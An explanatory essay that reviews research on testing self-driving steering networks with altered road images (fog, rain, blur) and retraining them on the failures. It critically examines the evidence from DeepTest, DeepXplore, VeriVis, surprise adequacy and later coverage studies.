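# Retraining steering networks on the test inputs that made them fail

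## How steering networks are trained, tested and retrained

A steering network is a neural network that takes one or more camera images of the road ahead and outputs a steering angle. Engineers train such networks on recordings of people driving, so a network can go badly wrong on images unlike those in its recordings, such as those showing fog, heavy rain, a blurred lens or a view shifted to one side. In the late 2010s, software-testing researchers began to write programs that find these failures automatically by altering ordinary road images and checking the predicted angle. They also proposed repairing the network by adding the altered images to the training data and training it again. In *DeepTest*, which describes an early program of this kind, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) compare this repair to finding and patching bugs in ordinary software. The two are only loosely alike, because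 a programmer can correct the faulty line, whereas a network's behaviour depends on hundreds of thousands of numerical weights, and the usual remedy is to train it again and measure the result.

### Learning to steer from recorded driving

The chipmaker NVIDIA built DAVE-2, the steering network that many later ones copy, and described it in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). Three cameras behind a car's windshield filmed the road while a computer logged the driver's steering. By the end of March 2016, the team had about 72 hours of driving, by day and night, in sun, fog, snow and rain. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in lane and sampled ten frames a second, because a higher rate yields near-duplicates. They also gave curves a larger share of the data to remove a bias towards driving straight.

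Each training example pairs one image with one number, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres. Using 1/r avoids an infinite value on a straight road, where r is infinite and 1/r is zero. Left turns are negative and right turns positive. The network has nine layers. The first rescales the pixel values, five convolutional layers pass small filters over the image to pick out features such as edges, and three fully connected layers combine those features into a steering command. In training, the network outputs a command for an image, the software compares it with the driver's, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the network's roughly 250,000 weights to reduce the squared difference. Nobody labels the lane lines or road edges in the images. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account from the same company, lists among the project's initial questions whether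 video paired with steering commands contains enough information to learn from at all.

Recordings of a car driving in the middle of the lane never show it recovering from a mistake, so the team added shifted and rotated views to the training data and corrected their steering labels to bring the car back to the middle.

Researchers without a test car mostly used public data from Udacity, an online education company that ran a steering-prediction contest in 2016. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, count 101,397 training frames and 5,615 test frames. The training frames come from five recordings totaling about 28 minutes of driving, compared with NVIDIA's 72 hours. The paper's descriptions of these recordings mention direct sunlight, shadows, tight turns and traffic, but no rain or fog.

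DeepTest's experiments use three of the contest's entries. Rambo, which came second, takes the differences between three consecutive frames as input and merges the outputs of three convolutional networks. Chauffeur, which came third, uses a convolutional network to extract features from each image and passes the features of the previous 100 images to an LSTM, a type of network that retains information from earlier inputs. Epoch, which came sixth, uses a single convolutional network. Its trained weights were not public, so Tian and colleagues trained a copy by following the Epoch team's instructions.

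### Measuring the error

The standard score for a steering network is the mean squared error, or MSE. For n images with recorded angles y and predicted angles ŷ,

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Take three images, with angles in degrees:

| Image | Recorded angle | Predicted angle | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −4 | −5 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 5 | −5 | 25 |

The squared errors sum to 27, so the MSE is 9 square degrees. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is 3 degrees, which is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the angle. Image C contributes 25 of the 27. Squaring makes one large error outweigh many small ones, so correcting the errors on a few images can lower a network's MSE a lot.

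Papers on the Udacity models sometimes confuse MSE with RMSE. In DeepTest, Tian and colleagues list a "reported MSE" of 0.06 for Rambo, while Oinar and Kim (2022), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, give its contest score as an RMSE of 0.056. The 0.06 is probably the same RMSE, rounded and mislabelled. A true MSE of 0.06 would mean an RMSE of about 0.24, and Du and colleagues get an RMSE of 0.21 on the test frames by predicting zero every time. It would be odd for the contest's runner-up to do worse than that, so DeepTest's error figures need some care.

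Scores like these come from offline tests, which compare predictions with recorded angles image by image. In a closed-loop test the network drives, so each prediction affects the next image. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) call this online testing in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, and judge the network by whether the simulated car strays 1.5 metres or more from the lane centre. Bojarski and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests, using a simulator that warped each frame of a recorded video to approximate the view from wherever the network had steered the car. They counted a human intervention whenever the car was more than a metre off centre, and treated each one as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90% autonomy.

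### When an altered image counts as a failure

When a program adds fog to a driving photograph, the new image has no recorded steering angle because no human drove through that fog. Metamorphic testing instead checks a rule, called a metamorphic relation, about how outputs should relate when the input changes. For example, someone who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same value for π − 1.3. For steering, the rule is that fog, rain, blur or a small rotation should leave the angle nearly unchanged.

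How nearly is a judgement. Tian and colleagues considered demanding identical angles and rejected it, because a car can safely tolerate small variations and the rule would raise too many false alarms. They settled on this:

(recorded angle of the seed image − angle predicted on the transformed image)² ≤ λ × MSE on the original images

The seed image is the unaltered photograph, and the tester chooses λ. Suppose λ is 5 and the three images in the table are the originals. The limit is then 5 × 9 = 45 square degrees, which corresponds to an error of about 6.7 degrees. Fog on image A moves the prediction from 1 degree to 6, so the squared error is 36 and the image passes. Fog on image C moves the prediction from 5 degrees to 3. The recorded angle is 10, so the squared error is 49 and the image fails.

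So the image on which fog moved the angle by five degrees passes, while the one on which it moved the angle by two degrees fails. This happens because DeepTest's rule measures distance from the human driver's angle, which combines the error caused by the fog with the error the network was already making. A failure-inducing input under this rule may be a frame on which the network was already inaccurate in clear weather.

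The number of failures also depends heavily on λ. For simple transformations such as blur and rotation, Tian and colleagues also required the MSE on the transformed images to stay within a margin of the MSE on the originals, because a large rotation may change the correct angle. With that margin at 0.03, they report 23,391 failures at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. They did not apply this filter to fog and rain. At λ = 5, the total over all three models was 6,339, of which 4,112 came from Rambo in fog. Tian and colleagues checked the failures by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms, though they call this check subjective.

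### Neuron coverage and the greedy search

A test generator also needs some way to decide which alterations to try. DeepTest's guide is neuron coverage, an analogue of the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs:

Neuron coverage = number of neurons activated by the inputs / total number of neurons

DeepTest counts a neuron as activated if its output, scaled by the outputs of its layer, exceeds a threshold of 0.2. A convolutional neuron produces a grid of values, so DeepTest averages them first. Chauffeur's convolutional network has 1,427 neurons by this count, and 100 unaltered images activated 658 of them, or 46%.

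The search tries to raise that figure by stacking transformations:

1. Put all the seed images on a stack and take one off.
2. Pick two transformations with random settings, say a rotation and a blur, and apply both to the image.
3. If the result activates neurons that no earlier image did, keep it as a test image, put it on the stack, and queue the two transformations so that the next tries on this image use them first.
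4. If it does not, count a failed try. After a fixed number of failed tries, take the next image off the stack.

The search is greedy, meaning it keeps any image that immediately raises coverage and never plans ahead. Kept images return to the stack to be altered again, so their alterations accumulate. On Chauffeur's convolutional network, 254 images made this way reached 88% coverage, compared with 75% for 7,000 images with one transformation each. One of Rambo's three networks already had 97% coverage from unaltered images, so the search could add very little.

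The published code differs slightly from the algorithm in the paper. The Chauffeur script in ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest* repository applies the second transformation to the parent image, which discards the first, so transformations stack only when a kept image becomes a parent. The script also takes every tenth frame from one stretch of a single recording as its 100 seed images, so they are far from 100 independent road scenes.

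The search collects images that activate new neurons without considering the steering angle, and the λ rule then identifies which of them are failures. This makes sense only if activating new neurons tends to coincide with new behaviour, and the evidence from 2017 is mixed. Tian and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between coverage and steering angle for Epoch, but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo, both statistically significant but very weak. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) still lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

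### The retraining loop

Retraining adds the images from such a search to the training data. An engineer generates altered images from seed images and selects some of them, such as those that break the metamorphic relation, those that raise coverage, or a random sample. Each selected image then needs a label. The simplest choice is the angle recorded for its seed image, which is reasonable for added fog but doubtful for a shifted view. The engineer trains the network on the old and new images together, then re-tests it on images kept out of training. Tian and colleagues did a version of this with Epoch, using fog and rain, and reported lower error afterwards.

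Much of the retraining loop resembles ordinary data augmentation, which adds randomly transformed training images without first testing where the network fails. According to Oinar and Kim, the Epoch team used small rotations, horizontal flips and random brightness in the original contest and found that these improved its results considerably. Stronger augmentation doesn't always help, though. Du and colleagues trained a copy of NVIDIA's design with three strengths of augmentation and got validation RMSEs of 0.09 with flips and cropping only, 0.10 with moderate changes added, and 0.19 with heavy ones. They trained for only 32 passes over the data and suspect that the moderate version might have done best with more. Anyone who compares retraining with augmentation therefore has to choose the augmentation strength carefully to avoid an unfairly weak baseline.

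Adversarial training is more similar to this kind of retraining, because it also looks for inputs that increase the network's error. The software computes the gradient of the error with respect to each pixel, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error. The network trains on the altered images, which keep their original labels and usually look unchanged to a person. A test generator like DeepTest instead chooses from a fixed set of visible changes that imitate weather, optics and camera position, and it needs no gradients.

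Searching for failures takes computing time that ordinary augmentation does not, so whether it is worthwhile depends on three things that experiments can check. The first is whether the retrained network makes smaller errors, both on altered images and on the plain ones it already handled. The second is whether any improvement extends to conditions the test generator never produced, such as snow or a low sun after retraining on fog and rain. The third is whether adding the same number of randomly altered images, without first looking for failures, would have reduced errors as much.

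## The first claims that retraining works

The early evidence on steering comes from one short experiment in the 2018 DeepTest paper. Tian and colleagues retrained their copy of Epoch, and its error fell on every set of images they tried.

### Epoch in rain and fog

The images came from HMB_3, a recording of one drive in Udacity's dataset. The experiment went as follows:

1. Make rainy and foggy versions of the HMB_3 frames, using effects built from Photoshop filters.
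2. Draw 66% of these altered images at random and train Epoch on them together with its original training data.
3. Run the old network and the retrained one on the other 34%, and on the unaltered versions of those same images.

| Test images | MSE before | MSE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 46% |

Tian and colleagues describe this as an improvement in accuracy of "up to 46%", which is how much the error fell on the rainy images alone.

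At face value this is a good result. Fog added 0.08 to Epoch's error on this drive before retraining and only 0.01 after. The network also got no worse in clear weather, although training on degraded images can reduce accuracy on clean ones. The training set contained none of the test images, so Epoch can't have memorised them. The clear-weather gain is less certain than the other two because the published figures have only two decimals. A drop from 0.10 to 0.09 could be anything from no change to a 19% reduction.

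### What else could explain the drop

The experiment didn't use DeepTest's search. Tian and colleagues drew the images at random from all those they had altered, regardless of which ones raised neuron coverage or made Epoch fail. At λ = 5 they had counted 199 failures for Epoch, 64 in rain and 135 in fog, but they don't say how many of these ended up in the training set, and they didn't count failures again after retraining. The experiment therefore shows that training on rain and fog helps in rain and fog, as one would expect of ordinary data augmentation, but not whether finding the failures first adds anything.

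A bigger problem is that the training and test images came from the same video. Udacity's cameras recorded about 20 frames a second (101,397 training frames, from three cameras, over 1,694 seconds). If HMB_3 has the same frame rate and the team used every frame, a car doing 50 km/h moved about 70 centimetres between one image and the next. With 66% of the images drawn at random, the chance that a foggy test image has at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, also in fog, is

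1 − 0.34² ≈ 88%

Counting the two frames on either side of a test image, all within a tenth of a second of it, raises the chance that at least one was in the training set to 1 − 0.34⁴, or about 99%. For nearly every test image, Epoch had probably trained on almost the same view of the road in the same weather, with almost the same steering angle. Putting each drive entirely in either the training set or the test set would have avoided this.

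The training and test sets may also overlap more directly. Tian and colleagues describe sampling from the altered images, which could mean that they pooled the rainy and foggy images before sampling. If so, about two-thirds of the rainy test images had a foggy version of the same frame in the training set. If they instead sampled frames and kept both versions of each frame in the same set, this overlap didn't occur. It is unclear from the paper which they did.

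One result seems to reflect this overlap. After retraining, Epoch made smaller errors in rain (0.07) than on the clear originals (0.09). Painting rain over a photograph removes information about the road, so the rainy version should be harder, as it was before retraining. But the new training images showed HMB_3 only in rain and fog, so the network may have partly learned how this particular drive looks in rain, which would explain the smaller errors. Chance could also explain them, since training involves randomness and the paper reports only one retraining.

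The experiment had no control copy of Epoch retrained on the same number of unaltered HMB_3 frames. The contest's training recordings total only about 28 minutes, so adding frames from another drive might well help even without fog. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the fall in error from 0.18 to 0.10 is due to the fog and how much to more footage of the test road. Extra training time may also have contributed. Tian and colleagues don't say whether they started from random weights or continued from the old ones, or how many passes they made over the data. Their copy of Epoch also started out slightly worse than the original, with an error of 0.10 against the 0.08 they list as its reported score, so it may have been easy to improve. They write that accuracy improved "significantly" but give no statistical test, although they do for several of their other experiments.

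Then there is the choice of network. At λ = 5, the failures in rain and fog were spread very unevenly:

| Network | Failures in rain | Failures in fog | Total | Error on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 64 | 135 | 199 | 0.10 |
| Chauffeur | 650 | 201 | 851 | 0.06 |
| Rambo | 27 | 4,112 | 4,139 | 0.05 |

Epoch, the only one of the three networks that Tian and colleagues retrained, accounts for about 4% of the total. Its count of 199 is low partly because DeepTest's limit scales with a network's own error on unaltered images, so Epoch, the least accurate of the three, gets the most generous limit. The low count therefore doesn't show that Epoch was the most robust of the three before retraining.

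Rambo in fog was the case that most needed repair, but it is unknown whether retraining would have repaired it. A fix that works for Epoch, which takes one image at a time, may not work for Rambo or Chauffeur, which use several.

### Whether the errors are MSE or RMSE

The mislabelling that probably affects Rambo's contest score in the DeepTest paper seems to extend to the retraining results, and this changes their size.

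The errors that Tian and colleagues label MSE appear to be RMSEs. The Udacity contest ranked its entries by RMSE, according to both Du and colleagues and Oinar and Kim, and the winning team, Komanda, scored 0.0512 on the private leaderboard. Tian and colleagues list "reported MSE" values of 0.06 for Rambo and Chauffeur and 0.08 for Epoch, about what one would expect for the RMSEs of the entries that placed second, third and sixth. Their own measurements are on the same scale, at 0.05 for Rambo, 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch, and the retraining results start from that 0.10. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which shares two authors with DeepTest, also gives Rambo's error as 0.058 and calls it MSE.

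An MSE of 0.10 would put Epoch's RMSE in clear weather at about 0.32, well above the 0.21 that Du and colleagues got by always predicting zero. This evidence is circumstantial, and sharper turns in HMB_3, a different recording, could explain part of the gap.

Tian and colleagues state that the networks output angles divided by 25, so multiplying by 25 gives the typical (RMSE) error in degrees under each reading:

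| Test images | If the figures are MSE | If the figures are RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 7.9° → 7.5° | 2.5° → 2.3° |
| Fog | 10.6° → 7.9° | 4.5° → 2.5° |
| Rain | 9.0° → 6.6° | 3.3° → 1.8° |

The figures in degrees are correct only if that statement about the scale is. Du and colleagues contradict it, describing the steering labels in the same dataset as inverse turning radii. The percentages don't depend on the scale. If the published figures are RMSE, the true MSE fell by 69% in fog, 71% in rain and 19% on the originals, so labelling them MSE made the improvement look smaller than it was. RMSE figures would also mean that fog had raised Epoch's error most of the way to that of a network that always predicts zero (0.18, compared with 0.21), and that retraining brought it back to roughly its clear-weather level.

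The mix-up could also affect the failure counts. If the team's software put 0.10 into the λ rule as though it were an MSE, the limit at λ = 5 was 0.5, and an image counted as a failure only if Epoch missed the driver's angle by almost 18 degrees. With the true MSE of 0.01, the limit would be 0.05, or an error of about 5.6 degrees, and many more images would have failed. The mix-up does not affect the retraining set, because Tian and colleagues drew it at random.

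### DeepXplore and the handwritten digits

The DeepTest team took neuron coverage from an earlier system, which Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, describe. DeepXplore needs several networks that do the same job, and treats an image as suspicious when they disagree about it. It starts from an image on which they all agree, picks one network, and changes the image step by step to raise this score:

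(the other networks' confidence in the agreed answer) − a × (the chosen network's confidence in it) + b × (the output of a neuron that no image has yet activated)

The weights a and b set how much each part counts in the search. The software computes how the score changes with each pixel and adjusts the image to raise the score, within limits that keep the result plausible, such as changing only the lighting or covering part of the picture with a rectangle. From 2,000 starting images, the search produced between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of three driving networks based on NVIDIA's design.

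Pei and colleagues report a retraining experiment on LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, three small networks that recognise handwritten digits, but none on those driving networks. They added 100 images generated by DeepXplore to the 60,000 original training images and trained for five more passes over the data. For comparison, they did the same with 100 randomly selected images and with 100 adversarial ones, which carry tiny changes designed to fool a network. Accuracy improved by 1–3% more with DeepXplore's images than with either alternative.

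This experiment is better than DeepTest's in one respect, because it compares the generated images with the same number of randomly chosen ones. The generated images improved accuracy more, which is surprising given that only one image was added for every 600 already in the training set. An effect that large from so few images calls for repeated runs, and Pei and colleagues report the average gain without its spread. The random images also seem to have been unaltered digits, while DeepXplore's had altered lighting. The extra accuracy could therefore come from the alteration rather than from the search for disagreements. Testing a set of digits with randomly altered lighting would have separated the two effects.

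The method is hard to carry over to steering because of how it labels images. Pei and colleagues used a majority vote, so if two of the three networks classified a digit as a 7, the image went into the training set as a 7. Three steering networks that output 2, 5 and 11 degrees have no majority. One could use the middle value or the average instead, but that is a different procedure, and the digit experiment doesn't show how well it would work.

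The DeepXplore paper reports an accuracy improvement of "up to 3%" for networks that classify digits, not for driving networks, but press coverage blurred this distinction. R&D World illustrated DeepXplore with a darkened photo of a road that makes one set of neurons steer left and two others steer right, and told readers that the system "automatically retrains the network to recognize the darker image and fix the bug". A few lines later, the article cited "a 3 percent improvement on average". Readers would naturally conclude that a driving network had become 3% more accurate.

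### Counting violations instead of errors

The remaining early result comes from VeriVis, the system in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*. Instead of searching for bad images, VeriVis tries all of them. This is possible because pixels have whole-number positions and brightness values, so many slightly different rotations of a picture round off to the same image. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, rotating it by up to two degrees either way gives at most 95,496 cases to check. For steering, Pei and colleagues call a network safe on an image x if, for every setting c of a transformation T,

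|f(T(x; c)) − f(x)| ≤ t

where f is the network's prediction and t is the tolerance, which they set at 0.1. Each setting that breaks the rule is a violation. The rule compares the network with its own prediction on the seed image rather than with the human driver, so it avoids DeepTest's habit of blaming the fog for errors that the network was making anyway.

VeriVis found many violations in four steering networks, namely Rambo and three based on NVIDIA's design. On average, about 90 of 200 brightness settings caused violations in Rambo. In one example, changing the brightness moved Rambo's prediction from almost straight ahead to 25 degrees right.

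For the retraining experiment, Pei and colleagues switched to VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, because it had a large number of violations. A violation means that transforming a picture changes the network's first choice of category. In the main tests, each picture had produced violations at an average of 5 of 9 blur settings, 39 of 200 brightness settings and 56 of 400 small shifts. They retrained VGG-16 on images that had caused violations, then counted violations on ten randomly chosen test pictures. In one version of the experiment, the new training images came from the same ten pictures, which made a drop in violations nearly guaranteed. In the other version, they came from different pictures, and the count still fell by up to 60.2%, the headline figure.

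The version with other pictures is the most convincing part of this early work. It rules out the possibility, still open for DeepTest's result, that the network had already trained on near-copies of the test images. It rules out little else, because the test set had only ten pictures, training and testing used the same transformations (blur, brightness and shifts), and Pei and colleagues didn't compare violating images with randomly transformed ones.

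They also don't report whether the retrained VGG-16 still classified ordinary photographs correctly, which can't be inferred from the violation count. A classifier that called every picture a dog would have no violations, and a steering network that always predicted zero would satisfy the rule above for every image and transformation but couldn't follow a bend. Retraining that makes a network's predictions less sensitive in general could therefore lower the count while making the steering worse. Tian and colleagues measured only Epoch's error after retraining, while Pei and colleagues measured only VGG-16's violations. Retraining one of the four steering networks on its violations and reporting both its error and its remaining violations would have been far more informative, and VeriVis had already produced the images for it.

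## Choosing which test inputs to add

A test generator can produce far more failures than an engineer would want to add to the training data. Nearly all of Rambo's weather failures in DeepTest, for example, were in fog. Adding them all would help Rambo in fog but hardly at all in rain, so the engineer needs a rule for choosing. Neuron coverage, the rule that DeepTest made popular, has done badly in later experiments, most of them on image classifiers. For steering networks, the best evidence for any rule shows a small and uncertain gain over random choice.

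### The candidate rules

DeepTest's coverage rule keeps an altered image if it activates a neuron that no earlier image did, which should make the training set more varied. The rule ignores the steering angle, so it also keeps images that the network already handles well.

A more direct approach is to rank images by the size of the violation, the squared error that DeepTest's λ rule limits. In training, each image changes the weights in proportion to its error, so an image with an error of 10 degrees changes them five times as much as one with an error of 2 degrees, other things being equal. But the largest errors often come from images with the wrong label or images too degraded for even a person to steer by.

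Surprise adequacy measures how unusual an image is to the network. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, run every training image through the network and record the outputs of one layer as a list of numbers, a(x) for an image x. They then estimate how densely the training images fill the region around a new image's list:

surprise(x) = −log[(1/n) × Σ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ))]

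Here n is the number of training images and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when two lists are identical. An image close to many training images has a high density and low surprise. With natural logarithms, a tenfold fall in density adds about 2.3 to the surprise. Choosing inputs by their surprise should help because networks tend to make more errors on inputs unlike their training data. Kim and colleagues also define a version for classifiers, based on distances to the nearest training images in the same class and in other classes. Steering has no classes, so they use only the density version for steering networks.

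Model uncertainty can be estimated by training K copies of the network from different starting weights and measuring how much they disagree:

uncertainty(x) = (1/K) × Σ (fₖ(x) − mean prediction)²

Here fₖ(x) is the angle that copy k predicts. If three copies predict 2, 5 and 11 degrees, the mean is 6 and the uncertainty is (16 + 1 + 25)/3 = 14. Disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, and measuring it requires no label. However, copies trained on the same sunny recordings may all make the same mistake in fog, and this rule would miss it.

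Random choice gives every candidate the same chance of being added. It needs no calculation and roughly preserves the mix of conditions in the pool, so the other rules are worth the extra calculation only if they work better.

### What neuron coverage tracks

The evidence for coverage in DeepTest is the rank correlation between the share of neurons an image activates and the angle the network predicts for it. The correlation is near 1 if the angle rises steadily with coverage and near 0 if there is no steady trend. It was 0.78 for Epoch, −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. Tian and colleagues conclude that coverage approximates the diversity of the tests well and can help find corner cases.

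Two of these three values are too close to zero to help much in choosing inputs. The correlations also differ in sign between the parts of Chauffeur and between those of Rambo. Chauffeur's convolutional network has a correlation of 0.28 and its LSTM −0.10, while Rambo's three networks have −0.19, 0.10 and −0.11.

Even Epoch's correlation of 0.78 between coverage and steering angle doesn't show that coverage finds useful training images. A network that steers perfectly could happen to activate more neurons on sharper left turns. Its coverage would correlate strongly with the angle, yet there would be no errors to repair. Tian and colleagues didn't measure the two things that matter for retraining: whether the network steers badly on the images that add coverage, and whether training on those images reduces its errors on other images.

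It is also unclear what the correlation of 0.78 measures. The results count left turns as positive, so a positive correlation should mean higher coverage on left turns. But a separate comparison of left and right turns found slightly higher coverage on right turns for Epoch. Perhaps Tian and colleagues correlated coverage with the sharpness of the turn and ignored its direction.

Work on classifiers suggests why coverage might depend on the steering angle. *NCCR* (2025), which proposes a different robustness measure based on neuron activity, compares the neuron outputs for 1,000 images sorted by class. Images of the same class produced very similar outputs on the same neurons, so the paper calls blindly raising coverage "unreasonable". If steering networks behave similarly, coverage may depend more on whether the image shows a bend than on whether the network steers wrongly on it.

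Choosing inputs by coverage may also select the wrong alterations. Of DeepTest's seven simple transformations, shear, which slants the image sideways, increased the number of neurons that Epoch activates per image the most, by a median of 398%, and blur increased it the least, by 21%. Yet at λ = 5, blur accounts for 27 of Epoch's failures and shear for none. Shear probably has none because DeepTest's MSE filter leaves out settings that may have changed the correct angle. This still counts against coverage as a selection rule, because a search that selects mostly sheared images will tend to collect ones that can't safely be labelled with the seed image's angle.

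Coverage can also change little when a network performs much worse. Kim and colleagues measured the coverage of a DAVE-2 network on 5,614 ordinary test images, then added 2,100 images from DeepXplore with altered lighting or black rectangles over part of the view. The network's MSE was 0.09 on the ordinary images and about 0.4 on two of the three kinds of altered image, but coverage rose only from 79.6% to 83.1%. The added images had a larger effect on surprise values, which went from covering 30% of the range that Kim and colleagues had set to covering 76%.

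### Surprise adequacy on a steering network

Kim and colleagues then retrained the DAVE-2 network on images chosen by surprise. They used DeepXplore's three kinds of image separately, and did the following for each:

1. Set an upper limit, U, on surprise.
2. Draw 100 images at random from those with surprise between 0 and U/4. Draw another 100 from the range up to U/2, another from the range up to 3U/4, and another from the full range.
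3. Train the existing network for five more passes on each set of 100.
4. Measure the MSE on all the generated images of that kind.

They repeated this 20 times and expected the wider ranges to do better because they contain more varied images. The average MSEs were:

| Surprise range | One rectangle | Several rectangles | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.4212 | 0.0964 | 0.3822 |
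| 0 to U/4 | 0.0586 | **0.0539** | 0.0573 |
| 0 to U/2 | **0.0540** | 0.0562 | **0.0560** |
| 0 to 3U/4 | 0.0554 | 0.0544 | 0.0570 |
| 0 to U | 0.0553 | 0.0561 | 0.0601 |

Retraining reduced the error a lot, and the range the images came from made little difference. The full range was never the best, and for lighting it was the worst, so the results don't support the prediction that a wider range works better.

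The study had no group of images chosen without regard to surprise, but the full range comes close, since it excludes only images above U. Compared with the full range, the best range had an MSE 2% lower for one rectangle, 4% lower for several and 7% lower for lighting. Given the spread over the 20 runs, these gaps are only about 1.5 to 2.3 standard errors. They also overstate the benefit of choosing images by surprise, because the best of the three ranges was picked after seeing the results. The best range differs from one kind of image to another, so an engineer wouldn't know in advance which to use.

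One possible reason for the poor result with lighting is that very surprising images are often of low quality. Kim and colleagues found that, among DeepTest's altered images for Chauffeur, those with higher surprise tended to be harder for a person to recognise. Training on them may teach the network little about steering.

Kim and colleagues also included the 100 images used for retraining in the test set. If that set was the 700 images of each kind that they used to measure coverage, the network had trained on a seventh of it. They don't report the error on ordinary images after retraining. The network could have become worse at normal driving, because the 100 altered images seem to have been the only training data in those five passes.

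DeepXplore had already selected these images because they made several networks disagree. Even the images sampled from the full range were therefore a random draw from failures, not from all altered images, so the experiment can't show whether failures are better training images than other altered images. Chauffeur might have provided a second steering result, but Kim and colleagues couldn't resume its training.

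The paper's headline figure, an improvement of "up to 77.5%", comes from a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its accuracy on one kind of adversarial image was 15.6% after retraining on inputs from the narrowest surprise range and 27.7% after retraining on inputs from the full range, a relative increase of 77.5%. This figure compares two surprise ranges and does not measure the gain over choosing inputs at random.

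### Retraining with and without new coverage

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups tested whether raising coverage makes networks more robust. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues trained 25 image classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs. They attacked each one with three methods that make small, targeted pixel changes, then retrained it separately on the images from each attack, which gave 100 networks including the originals.

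They then tested whether robustness rose most where the new images had raised coverage most. One of their robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest pixel change that can alter a classification. Across several coverage measures, the only significant correlation between the gain in coverage and the gain in robustness was negative.

This is weaker evidence against the coverage rule than it looks. Dong and colleagues added all the successful attack images, whether or not they raised coverage. Their correlations therefore compare different networks and attacks, but an engineer needs to choose which images to retrain one network on.

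*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies from 2020 that came closer to that question. Yan and colleagues retrained networks with images from DeepHunter, a coverage-guided generator, and found that robustness didn't rise in step with coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported a result about finding failures rather than retraining on them. When they changed a gradient-based attack so that it also raised coverage, it became worse at finding errors.

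Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They split a classifier's training images into batches, altered each batch at random with changes such as rotation, blur and noise, and kept only the images that the network misclassified. In one version of the experiment, they expanded the training data with the misclassified images that raised coverage, and in the other with those that didn't. They retrained after each batch, so the next batch tested the updated network.

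Every added image in both versions was a failure, so the comparison isolates the effect of coverage. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the retrained networks on any of 11 measures, including how often adversarial images fooled them and how confident they were in their mistakes. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The procedure also doesn't force the two sets of added images to be the same size, which could have hidden a difference or created one.

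Defenders of coverage can reasonably reply that both Dong and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested only classifiers, and mostly measured resistance to adversarial images. A network can resist tiny pixel changes and still steer badly in fog. Dong and colleagues also accept that some other coverage measure might correlate with robustness.

Coverage was meant to find failures, and the guided search in DeepTest seems to find many, but coverage may not be the reason. The search made 221 images for Epoch and 864 for Rambo, and Tian and colleagues count 65 and 666 failures from guided search. If these are the same images, 29% of Epoch's and 77% of Rambo's failed. But the search piles alterations on the same image, which would raise the error even if it ignored coverage. A fair control would stack random alterations just as deeply without checking coverage, and Tian and colleagues didn't run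 one.

Coverage may still help with steering, but these replies aren't evidence that it does. An engineer who already has a pool of failures currently has no good reason to calculate coverage when choosing among them.

### Large errors and variety

Coverage was supposed to make the added images more varied. Although it failed, variety may still be useful. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) tested variety more directly in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, though not on steering. Their segmentation network labels every pixel of a street photograph as car, road, building and so on.

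DESIGNATE places a virtual car in a simulator and takes the simulator's map of what each pixel shows. A generative adversarial network (GAN), trained on real street photographs, turns this map into a realistic image. The map also serves as the image's label. DESIGNATE then uses a genetic search to look for car positions that produce large errors and images unlike those already kept. To measure the difference between two images, it passes both through a separate image-recognition network and calculates the distance between the features that network extracts.

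Attaoui and colleagues added up to 900 images from each generator to the 2,975 original training images, retrained for 100 passes, and repeated this ten times. They tested the results on 500 real photographs. The score is the overlap between predicted and actual car pixels, from 0 to 1. They also ran the experiment on images of Mars, averaging the overlap over all types of terrain. The median scores were:

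| Images added | Streets | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, no retraining | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| None, but 100 more passes | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Random realistic images | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Search for large errors only | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Search for large errors and different pixels | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Search for large errors and different features | **0.90** | **0.53** |
| The same search without the GAN | 0.86 | 0.46 |

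Retraining on images found by searching only for large errors beat retraining on random images by just 0.01 in both settings. Searching for varied features as well gained another 0.04 on streets and 0.03 on Mars. On streets, the errors-only search found harder images than the full system did (median overlap before retraining was 0.67, compared with 0.77), but they were less useful for training. So choosing the largest violations may be a poor rule if they are all of the same kind.

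These differences are modest for any one photograph. On streets, a score drawn from the network retrained with DESIGNATE's images beat one from the network retrained with random images about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The largest gain was on the hardest photographs. The score that 95% of photographs exceeded rose from 0.00 to 0.34 with the full system and stayed at 0.00 with every other set of images.

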